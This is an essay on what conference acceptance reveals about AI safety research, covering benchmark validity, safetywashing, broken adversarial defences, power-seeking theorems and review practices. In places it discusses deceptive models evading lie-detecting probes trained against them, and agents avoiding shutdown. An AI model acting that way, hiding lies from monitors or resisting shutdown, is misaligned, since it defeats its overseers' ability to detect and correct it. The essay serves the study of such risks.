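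### Safety papers in the proceedings

In July 2026, researchers published a count of safety papers at the three conferences. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes were safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The count excluded NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet made its decisions. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were classified as safety.

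| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286) together account for 73% of the total. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and red-teaming means looking for ways to make a model misbehave.

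Some topics that safety researchers often discuss hardly appear. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control (how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm). Five are on model organisms (models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it), and two are on AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern).

The small counts are especially uncertain because each paper gets only one topic. A paper that trains a deceptive model and then looks for the deception inside it could count as interpretability, scheming or model organisms. The boundaries between the four main classes are also unclear. A paper on why language models make false statements might be in the safety class or the truthfulness class, depending on the wording of its abstract.

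Most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with safety, so if the model wrongly classed even 1% of them as safety papers, that would add more than 500 to the total, nearly a quarter of it. The 2019 figure suggests the real error rate is lower. The model found only nine safety papers among 2,701 that year, so it misclassified at most about 0.3% of the others. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 2,328 papers counted as safety would be mistakes. But authors may now use the language of safety for work they would once have described differently, in which case part of the growth comes from a change in wording.

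The count also covers only accepted papers. Two papers on AI welfare would be an ordinary result from eight submissions, but evidence of a serious obstacle if there had been 100. The growth since 2019 could come from more submissions, more favourable committees, or both. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% while the number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold, so a large increase in submissions must explain most of the growth.

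### Work that no committee saw

A paper can be missing from the proceedings because a committee rejected it, because its authors never submitted it, or because it has not yet been published there. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* appeared in August 2022 as a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety researchers use. It explained to machine learning researchers why advanced AI systems might come to pursue undesirable goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) posted a preprint under the same title that month, but the paper did not appear in conference proceedings until ICLR published it in 2024.

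It can be difficult for outsiders to tell whether a paper was rejected or never submitted. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of steering a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations, without further training. The authors had presented the idea in a forum post before writing the paper. A co-author's web page lists the paper as a preprint but also links to an ICLR submission record, so they seem to have submitted it. The listing doesn't give the outcome.

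AI companies also publish research on their own websites. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described AI agents that search the literature for ways to fix a particular safety problem, propose a method, and test it by training another model for about 30 minutes. The agents repeat this many times to improve scores on safety benchmarks, and the company rejects methods that make the model much less capable. On its own blog, a company can publish such work immediately and at any length, and it can choose what to publish and who, if anyone, reviews it first.

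Companies also submit safety research to conferences. In the July 2026 count, 107 safety papers have at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 have one from OpenAI and 51 have one from Anthropic. A general policy of avoiding conferences therefore can't explain why a company report is absent from the proceedings.

For conceptual work, the obstacle may be the lack of a suitable venue. The July 2026 count includes only 27 papers on agent foundations, which studies goals and decision-making in the abstract. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a journal that will initially favour conceptual and theoretical research, including the theory of agents and formal safety proofs. Its founders evidently think existing venues leave a gap, but the plan alone doesn't show whether conferences were rejecting such work or researchers preferred to publish it elsewhere.

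A paper's absence from conferences should lower a reader's opinion of it less when fewer authors submit their work. In the earlier illustration, a quarter of papers are of the kind committees favour, and authors who submit try up to three times. If every author submits, a paper that never gets in has a 2% chance of being that kind. If half of authors never submit, and their papers are as good as everyone else's, the chance is 16%. If nine in ten never submit, it is 24%, almost the same as the 25% for all papers.

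Authors who don't submit may differ from those who do. Some hold a paper back because they know it is weak, which would make absence from a conference a worse sign than these figures suggest. Others already have the readers they want and gain little from waiting three to five months for a committee's decision. A reader can often find out which applies by asking the authors whether they submitted the paper and, if so, what the reviewers wrote.

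## Whether accepted safety papers address the danger they name

Accepted safety papers often reveal little about the danger described in their introductions, even when their results are correct and original and their methods beat the baselines. In a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, almost half of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, seven failed wholly or partly against the kind of attacker their papers described.

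### How a sound paper can miss its threat model

The invented probe paper's introduction describes a model that deceives its developers unprompted, but the test set contains only lies the model was told to tell. Those lies may look different inside the model from unprompted ones, so the results may not carry over to the problem in the introduction.

The paper may also test the probe on the wrong kind of model. If developers penalise every lie the probe catches during training, the model could learn to tell lies that the probe misses. An experiment on a model trained without the probe can't show whether the probe would still work after such training.

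Even the probe's 95% accuracy may be the wrong number to report. Suppose the probe flags 95% of lies and 5% of honest answers, and that one answer in 1,000 is a lie when people use the model. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 lies and also flag 4,995 honest answers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The reported accuracy would be correct for a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, but a developer who has to investigate every alarm also needs to know how many of them are likely to be real.

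None of this would make the paper's results wrong. The paper could fix the mismatch by claiming only that the probe detects instructed lies in one model, though its introduction would then be less exciting.

### Why reviewers seldom ask

The review forms have no separate rating for relevance. Reviewers rate soundness by comparing the claims with the evidence, and the probe paper's main claim is about its test set. The danger appears only as motivation, so a reviewer can easily treat it as background.

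Many reviewers probably also know little of the safety literature. Conferences recruit many reviewers from among authors, and only 6.1% of the papers accepted in 2025 were about safety, according to the previous section's count. If conferences drew groups of four reviewers at random from a pool with that mix, 78% of the groups would include no safety researcher.

The real figure should be lower because conferences try to match reviewers to topics. But reviewers who know a paper's method may not know its threat model well. The probe paper would probably go to people who work on interpretability, a much more common topic at these conferences than scheming and deception. They would know how to build a good probe, but might not have thought much about how a deceptive model would behave.

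Requests for more baselines don't necessarily help, because reviewers tend to ask for results on benchmarks that earlier papers used. If a popular benchmark measures the wrong thing, each new paper repeats the mistake, even though the comparison looks more thorough each time.

### What accepted benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure, such as reasoning or honesty. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks at ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and three language-processing conferences. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

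| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% reflects a low standard. It counts any paper that gave some argument for validity, such as that its tasks came from real programming work, whether or not the argument was convincing.

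Some benchmarks didn't define what they measured, and the experts considered 47.8% of the definitions that were given contested. As a result, only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of something alignment benchmarks often try to measure without an agreed meaning. A refusal to discuss drug doses might count as harmless on one benchmark and as a failure to help a nurse on another. A model that refused more often could then score higher on the first and lower on the second without either score being wrong.

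The lack of statistical tests makes it hard to tell whether one model is really safer than another. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 85% and 80% differ by less than one standard error if the two results are independent, so a table that puts the higher score in bold may be highlighting noise.

Most of the papers behind these percentages are about other subjects. Alignment accounts for only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36 papers. The experts' judgements also varied. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

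The review covers only accepted papers, as do the error counts discussed earlier, so it can't show whether acceptance is evidence that a benchmark is valid. But it does show that publication at a leading conference isn't enough reason to assume a benchmark is valid.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A model may also score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

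Ren and colleagues first gave 26 chat models a single capability score each, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models, and it accounts for 71% of the variation in those results. They then adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, ranked the models by capability score and by each benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

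| Benchmark | What researchers use it to study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing models more capable than their supervisors | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
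| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability about as strongly as the capability tests correlate with each other (0.675 on average). A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and call the model more honest, when the score may only reflect greater factual knowledge. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem.

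That fraction depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers have used both in oversight experiments, but it isn't surprising that more capable models do better on them. A high correlation also doesn't make a benchmark invalid, since a real safety property may improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve.

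A high correlation matters much less when a paper compares two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models is 0.96, so differences in score between models mostly reflect differences in accuracy. Within a single model, it can still show whether a new method improves calibration. A measure of calibration error alone has a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, so it avoids most of the problem.

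Researchers could therefore agree to use the correlated benchmarks only for comparisons within one model. Ren and colleagues doubt this would last, because later users often ignore a benchmark's intended use. They point out that Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part as an ordinary question-answering comparison.

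Later work has found related problems in tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision):

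F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.69. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results.

The scoring rule also affects how closely R-Judge tracks capability. The correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they scored only the safe records. A reader can't tell whether a benchmark mainly measures capability without knowing its scoring rule.

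The benchmarks also rank models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so some weak models may look safe because they are incompetent. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, since other weak models completed much more of the harmful tasks.

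These benchmarks test different behaviours, so disagreement between them doesn't by itself show that any of them is invalid. AgentHarm scores correlated fairly well with scores on a separate jailbreak test (0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge), which is reassuring because both measure compliance with harmful requests. The problem is treating a single score as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

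Wang and colleagues also give an example of why the missing statistical tests matter. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

### From a score to actual harm

Even a benchmark that measures a safety behaviour well may be a poor measure of how much harm a model causes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks their creators had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

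To show what a pass rate leaves out, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of test requests related to self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These rates don't look hugely different. But self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a large collection of real conversations and sexual ones 5.93%. By Yu and colleagues' formula, the model would answer about 11 self-harm requests and 9,000 sexual ones per million queries. (Their own table gives about 1,200 for the latter, which doesn't match its inputs.)

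Refusal rates don't measure harm. One answer that helps someone injure themselves could be worse than thousands of sexual stories, and some answers to harmful requests are useless. Raising a refusal rate from 85% to 95% may be a real improvement, but readers can't tell without knowing who sends such requests and what happens when the model answers.

### Defences tested against too weak an attacker

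Research on image classifiers provides a historical test of whether accepted papers addressed the threat they described. An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2018, ICLR accepted several papers on defending against or detecting such images.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine of these papers, each claiming that its defence could resist an attacker who had full access to the classifier and knew about the defence. It left out two papers that offered mathematical proofs of security and one that considered only an attacker with less access. Its attacks defeated six of the nine defences completely and one partially.

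Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model in its own paper, including the limit on how much an attacker could alter an image. Under the strongest attack reported in one paper, the classifier still recognised 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero. Another defence fell from a reported 46% accuracy to 9%.

The original papers included attacks, and a reviewer would have seen tables in which the defended classifiers did well. But the attacks were weaker than those the described attacker could have used, so the experiments tested an easier threat than the one in the papers' claims. Two of the papers mentioned a stronger attack and dismissed it as impractical.

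A defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Athalye and colleagues recommend that authors state a precise and realistic threat model, make claims specific enough to test, and design new attacks after finalising the defence. A standard list of older attacks isn't enough, because a defence can block all of them and still fail against someone who knows how it works. Many language-model benchmarks have a similar limitation, since the tests for predefined risks that Yu and colleagues describe include jailbreak tests with fixed sets of prompts.

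The case also shows how a likelihood ratio differs from a final probability. Only two of the nine papers avoided this kind of failure, so the odds that such a paper's defence held up were about 2 to 7. Acceptance could still have been useful evidence. If only one in ten submitted defences would have held up, the odds before acceptance were 1 to 9, and acceptance improved them by a factor of about 2.6. A reader would then have been right to trust an accepted defence more than a rejected one while still expecting it to fail. Nine papers from one year are too few to give a general failure rate, and nobody tested the rejected papers in the same way.

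Knowing whether ICLR had chosen a paper for an oral or a poster presentation would not have helped much in predicting which papers passed. At least one of the seven that failed was an oral, and one of the two that passed was a poster.

### A theorem about seeking power

A theoretical paper can discuss a danger that its proof does not fully establish. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which NeurIPS published in 2021, addresses the worry that intelligent agents with many different goals would try to gain power over people.

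The proofs concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues define power as the agent's average ability to get reward across many possible reward functions. They prove that, if the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open.

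Suppose, for example, that an agent can settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. The states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent settles in the one with the highest reward. The off state has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent does best by avoiding it. The theorems extend this kind of counting to much larger environments, including ones where actions have random effects.

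In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorems and conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledge that real trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. They also say they don't yet formally understand when policies that seek power would disempower others. A committee could therefore accept the paper for its mathematics without endorsing the conjecture.

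Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't support the fear of catastrophe. An agent that avoids being switched off does not necessarily want to take control of humanity. To justify that fear, someone would have to show that agents will want so much power, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

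Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the environment is described. Suppose the small example has nine harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different kinds of sheep, instead of the single off state. The agent then has 12 places to settle, and one of the nine has the highest reward in 75% of assignments. The agent would therefore usually confine itself to counting sheep, according to the same method that predicted it would usually avoid the off switch.

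One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between the nine harmless states and being switched off. Thorstad finds this plausible, but it means that counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Turner has since criticized this line of research too. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner writes of having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems, and in a footnote calls this paper and its sequel "irrelevant counting arguments".

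Turner objects that reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that a system trained this way need not have reward as its goal. Turner also objects that training doesn't pick a network at random from all those that fit the data, and quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. Far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than fit both, so random selection would almost never produce a network that can add, yet trained networks do learn addition. Counting reward functions likewise can't show what goals a trained AI system will have.

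Turner does not withdraw the theorems in these remarks and still considers the paper well written within its scope, but now agrees with an early critic that focusing on optimal policies was a mistake. The remarks also don't show that AI systems won't seek power. Turner remains worried about people building autonomous agents and giving them large projects. When a commenter asked about training powerful systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in varied environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

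The NeurIPS acceptance was therefore reasonable evidence that the mathematics was sound and new, but much weaker evidence about whether trained AI systems would seek power, which is the question many readers cared about. The reviewers in 2021 were also unlikely to be specialists in that question, since safety papers were still very rare at these conferences.

### How the same conferences correct the record

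Conference review can also make claims about safety easier to test. Before Turner and colleagues' paper, arguments about power-seeking were mostly informal, and people could disagree for years about what the words meant. The paper defined its terms and stated its assumptions, which allowed Thorstad to identify the step that fails. The image-classifier papers stated how much an attacker could change an image and how accurate the classifier would remain. Those numbers allowed Athalye and colleagues to show more clearly that the claims were wrong.

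Reviewers from outside AI safety may also help by questioning ideas that people in the field take for granted, such as why a result matters for safety. Turner quotes members of the US Congress who complained that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and would benefit from criticism by other experts. Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem, "safety by association", in which people treat work as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Double-blind review should weaken this effect, at least when reviewers haven't seen the preprint.

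Several of the corrections in this section were also conference papers. ICML published Athalye and colleagues' study in 2018, the same year ICLR published the defences. NeurIPS published *Safetywashing* in 2024 and Bean and colleagues' review in 2025. In 2022, it published the sequel to the power-seeking paper, in which Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They showed that many other ways of making decisions lead to similar tendencies, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the agent toward different goals. This answered one objection to the earlier paper, but Turner's 2024 criticism of counting applies to both.

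Corrections seem to arrive faster when a claim is easier to test. Athalye and colleagues posted their results in February 2018, before that year's ICLR met. They had specific claims to check, and complete code was available for four of the nine papers. Turner's public criticism of the power-seeking work appeared in a forum post more than two years after NeurIPS accepted it. A correction also doesn't change the original paper's status. All seven defences that failed are still accepted ICLR papers, and someone who reads only the proceedings may never learn that they failed.

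## What acceptance adds when better evidence is at hand

Someone who has studied a paper and its reviews usually learns little more from the decision to accept it. Acceptance is most useful to readers who can't judge the work themselves. Even for them, a replication or a specialist's criticism is often stronger evidence.

### When the decision becomes redundant

If a reader knows everything the committee knew about a paper and can judge it equally well, acceptance is no further evidence that the main result is correct. The committee had nothing else to base its decision on, so given that knowledge, it was just as likely to accept the paper whether the result was correct or not. The likelihood ratio for acceptance is therefore 1, and what the reader knows is said to *screen off* the decision.

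Most readers fall short of this. The table below extends an earlier illustration, in which 60% of submitted papers were correct and the committee noticed a quarter of serious errors, giving acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. It compares a reader who can't check the paper with two who check it and find no serious error.

| Reader | Probability correct before the decision | After acceptance |
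|---|---|---|
| Cannot judge the mathematics | 60% | 67% |
| Notices half of serious errors, independently of the committee | 75% | 80% |
| Notices half of serious errors, including all that the committee would notice | 75% | 75% |

In this illustration, acceptance is evidence of correctness only because it implies that the committee noticed no serious error. Public reviews can show this directly, even if the committee rejected the paper for lack of novelty. A rejected paper whose reviews contain no technical objection can therefore be as likely to be correct as an accepted one.

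A conference's decision can add information even for an expert who has read the paper. Reviewers and area chairs discuss papers without the authors, and the published record may not include everything they considered. If reviewers liked a paper and the area chair still rejected it, the area chair may have found a serious problem, so the written justification is worth reading. An expert who hopes a result is true may also overlook errors that a stranger would catch, and should then give the committee's decision more weight.

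### What public reviews contain

Pangram, which makes software that detects AI-written text, has a page reproducing four reviews of the ICLR 2026 submission *Multi-Sample Preference Optimization for Generative Model Alignment*. It labels each review by whether the software judges it to be AI-written. The submission extends a common method of training language models on pairs of answers in which people prefer one to the other. It compares groups of answers instead, because properties such as diversity belong to a group rather than a single answer.

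| Reviewer | Soundness (1 to 4) | Contribution (1 to 4) | Overall rating | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 2 (reject) | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 6 (just above the threshold) | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 4 (just below the threshold) | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 4 (just below the threshold) | 4 |

All four reviewers rated the paper's soundness as good. They disagreed mainly about how much it contributed. The fourth wrote that moving from single answers to groups "reads as expected algebra rather than a new learning principle", and even the second, who gave the highest rating, considered the novelty moderate. A rejection on these grounds would be almost no evidence that the results were wrong.

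The written objections are more useful than the scores to someone deciding whether to use the method. The third reviewer pointed out that the paper lacked a simple baseline, applying the old method to every pairing of a preferred answer with a dispreferred one. If that works equally well, a developer has little reason to switch. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether some experiments used a biased estimate, and thought the paper overstated one of its results.

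Author replies can settle such points. An objection about a missing comparison is answered if the authors ran the comparison and their method still did better, but it stands if they replied only that the comparison was outside the paper's scope. Replies from ICLR 2026 need some caution. ICLR reports that midway through the discussion period, someone released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions, and that reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed.

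Reviews can also show that high scores rest on little checking. SafeFlowMatcher, another ICLR 2026 submission on Pangram's site, presents a method for planning a robot's movements with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Two reviewers gave it an 8 and one gave it a 4. One of those who gave an 8 chose a confidence level that means they did not carefully check the mathematics. Pangram's software classed the other two reviews as fully AI-generated, including the one that gave a 4, which was the only review of the three to claim a careful check.

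Whether or not these labels are right, a reader can check the reviews' objections. One review labelled as AI-generated notes that the guarantee requires an accurate mathematical description of which states are safe, and that errors in this description could make unsafe states appear safe. It adds that the step that corrects an unsafe plan may have no solution if the robot's movements are tightly limited. Both objections concern relevance, because they bear on whether the guarantee would hold for a real robot, and a reader who knew only that the paper was accepted would not learn of them.

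### When a short argument outweighs an acceptance

A specialist's criticism can settle a question that a committee left open. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, proposed a way to find knowledge in a language model without relying on the model's output. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster in 2023, with "AI safety" and "honesty" among its keywords.

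The method, called contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A probe reads the model's activations and gives the two statements probabilities *p* and *q* of being true. Training pushes the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is zero when the probe is certain that one of the statements is false. The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would meet both conditions.

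Any yes-or-no property of the question can meet them. Suppose a probe sets *p* to 1 and *q* to 0 if the question mentions a banana, and does the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score without any information about truth. Critics proved a general version of this in 2023 and ran experiments in which such methods picked up the most prominent feature in the activations instead of knowledge.

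Anyone who follows the banana example can see that a perfect score doesn't show that a probe has found knowledge. ICLR's acceptance of the paper should not change that reader's mind. The acceptance is still some evidence about the paper's other claims, such as the reported accuracies, because the counterexample doesn't affect those.

A forum post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, raised a different problem. Burns and colleagues measured how often their probe gave the right answer, and reported a 4% improvement. But accuracy measures knowledge only if the model knows the right answer to every question. If the model holds a false belief, a probe that reads that belief perfectly would be marked wrong.

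### What other signals can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released code and data | Whether the reported numbers come out again, and how the authors got them | Whether the test measures what the authors say it does |
| Independent replication | Whether another team gets the result, perhaps with other models or data | A design flaw that both teams share |
| Re-testing by an adversary | That a defence fails | Attacks that nobody has thought of yet |
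| Criticism by a specialist | A gap between the experiment and the threat model | Mistakes that most specialists in the area make |
| Authors' ranking of their own papers | Which of their papers they think matter most | How the work compares with other people's |
| AI error checker | Mistakes visible in the text | Information the authors left out |

Released code is valuable mainly because others can use it to check the work. Someone has to look for problems such as test questions in the training data, because just rerunning the code would not reveal them.

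Re-testing by an adversary is most informative when the attack succeeds. After Athalye and colleagues broke the image-classifier defences discussed in the previous section, readers did not need ICLR's decisions to judge whether those defences worked. A failed attack is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the attacker's skill and effort.

A lack of criticism is weak evidence that a paper is sound unless someone has checked it. Suppose a specialist who studies a flawed paper finds the flaw 80% of the time and never objects to a sound one. If the reader knows that a specialist has studied the paper and found nothing, the likelihood ratio for soundness is 1/0.2, or 5. If specialists study only one paper in ten and the reader doesn't know which, the lack of criticism has a ratio of 1/0.92, or about 1.1. Many safety papers are probably in the second situation.

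Authors know their own work well, but they greatly overestimate its chance of acceptance. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed people who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021. They told authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years, yet the median author gave their own paper a 70% chance. The conference accepted 25.8% of papers that year.

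Asking authors to rank their papers avoids this problem, since they can't put all of them first. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers also disagreed about a third of the time. That rate of disagreement implies that each co-author picked the better paper about 79% of the time, if they judged independently and were equally accurate. The real figure is probably lower, because co-authors talk to each other and may overrate the same paper. Rastogi and colleagues suggest there may be no objective answer to which paper is better.

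Researchers' rankings of their own papers still contain information that the acceptance decision does not, as citation counts from ICML 2023 suggested. Conferences don't usually publish these rankings, but a reader can ask researchers which of their papers they consider best.

### AI error checkers

AI systems now find many planted errors that human reviewers would probably miss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as consistency. Twelve AI systems then reviewed the papers.

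On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, catching 81% of all errors and 91% of the mathematical ones. No system caught more than 60% of the citation errors. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on clean copies.

The choice of system matters a great deal. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Two smaller models trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning. Detailed instructions also helped. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of errors when asked only for a referee report and 37% with detailed instructions.

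Suppose a checker finds 81% of serious errors and wrongly reports a serious error in 10% of correct papers. A result of no serious errors then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.19, or about 4.7, and raises a 60% chance of correctness to 88%. Acceptance raised the same 60% chance only to 67% in the table above. This comparison probably overstates the checker's advantage, since planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones and a panel of AI models judged most of the results.

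Checkers are much worse at noticing what a paper leaves out. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the worst system caught 30 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and excluded data. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A safety paper might similarly leave out how many prompts the team tried before a model misbehaved.

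Both tests also leave out importance and relevance. A pilot at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, suggests that AI reviewers are weaker at judging these. According to the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, all 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, without a score. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance, and sometimes dwelt on trivial points. Of the reviewers who responded, 47% said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to notice, 49% said it had missed something humans would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

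### Journals that certify correctness

A decision is easier to interpret if the committee judges papers on fewer criteria. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks reviewers whether clear and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They don't have to find the paper important or highly original. Authors whose evidence is too weak for a broad claim can get the paper accepted by narrowing the claim.

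This makes the meaning of a TMLR acceptance clearer but doesn't prove that TMLR's reviewers catch more errors. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker flagged potentially substantive mistakes in a larger share of papers at TMLR than at ICLR or NeurIPS, though TMLR papers can be longer, which leaves more room for mistakes.

The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) also judges papers mainly on technical correctness. Until October 2026 it reviewed all its papers at once for an annual conference. Its editors say that this led them to assign reviewers by availability, not necessarily by expertise, and that the fixed decision date sometimes kept them from evaluating a paper properly. The journal now accepts submissions all year so that expert editors can choose reviewers who know the topic.

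### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. Its homepage has listed four papers under review, two of which still had no reviewers, so it is too early to judge how well its review process works.

The Alignment Journal has three main criteria. The claims must be correct, the paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The last criterion is closer to a test of relevance than anything on the standard conference review forms. The journal also requires authors to state caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary.

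The journal's scope excludes much of what safety researchers publish. A paper's main claim should still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark it used. The editors will usually decline benchmark papers without review, along with papers on attacks or defences that don't engage with theory. They would probably decline the invented probe paper too, unless it included an argument about what such probes can show in general. A rejection by this journal may therefore mean only that a paper was out of scope.

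The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, and its founders expected the rate to be roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under a formula in the journal's early plans, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $500, plus $100 for each week it arrived ahead of a four-week deadline. An excellent review would earn double the base amount. The founders consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

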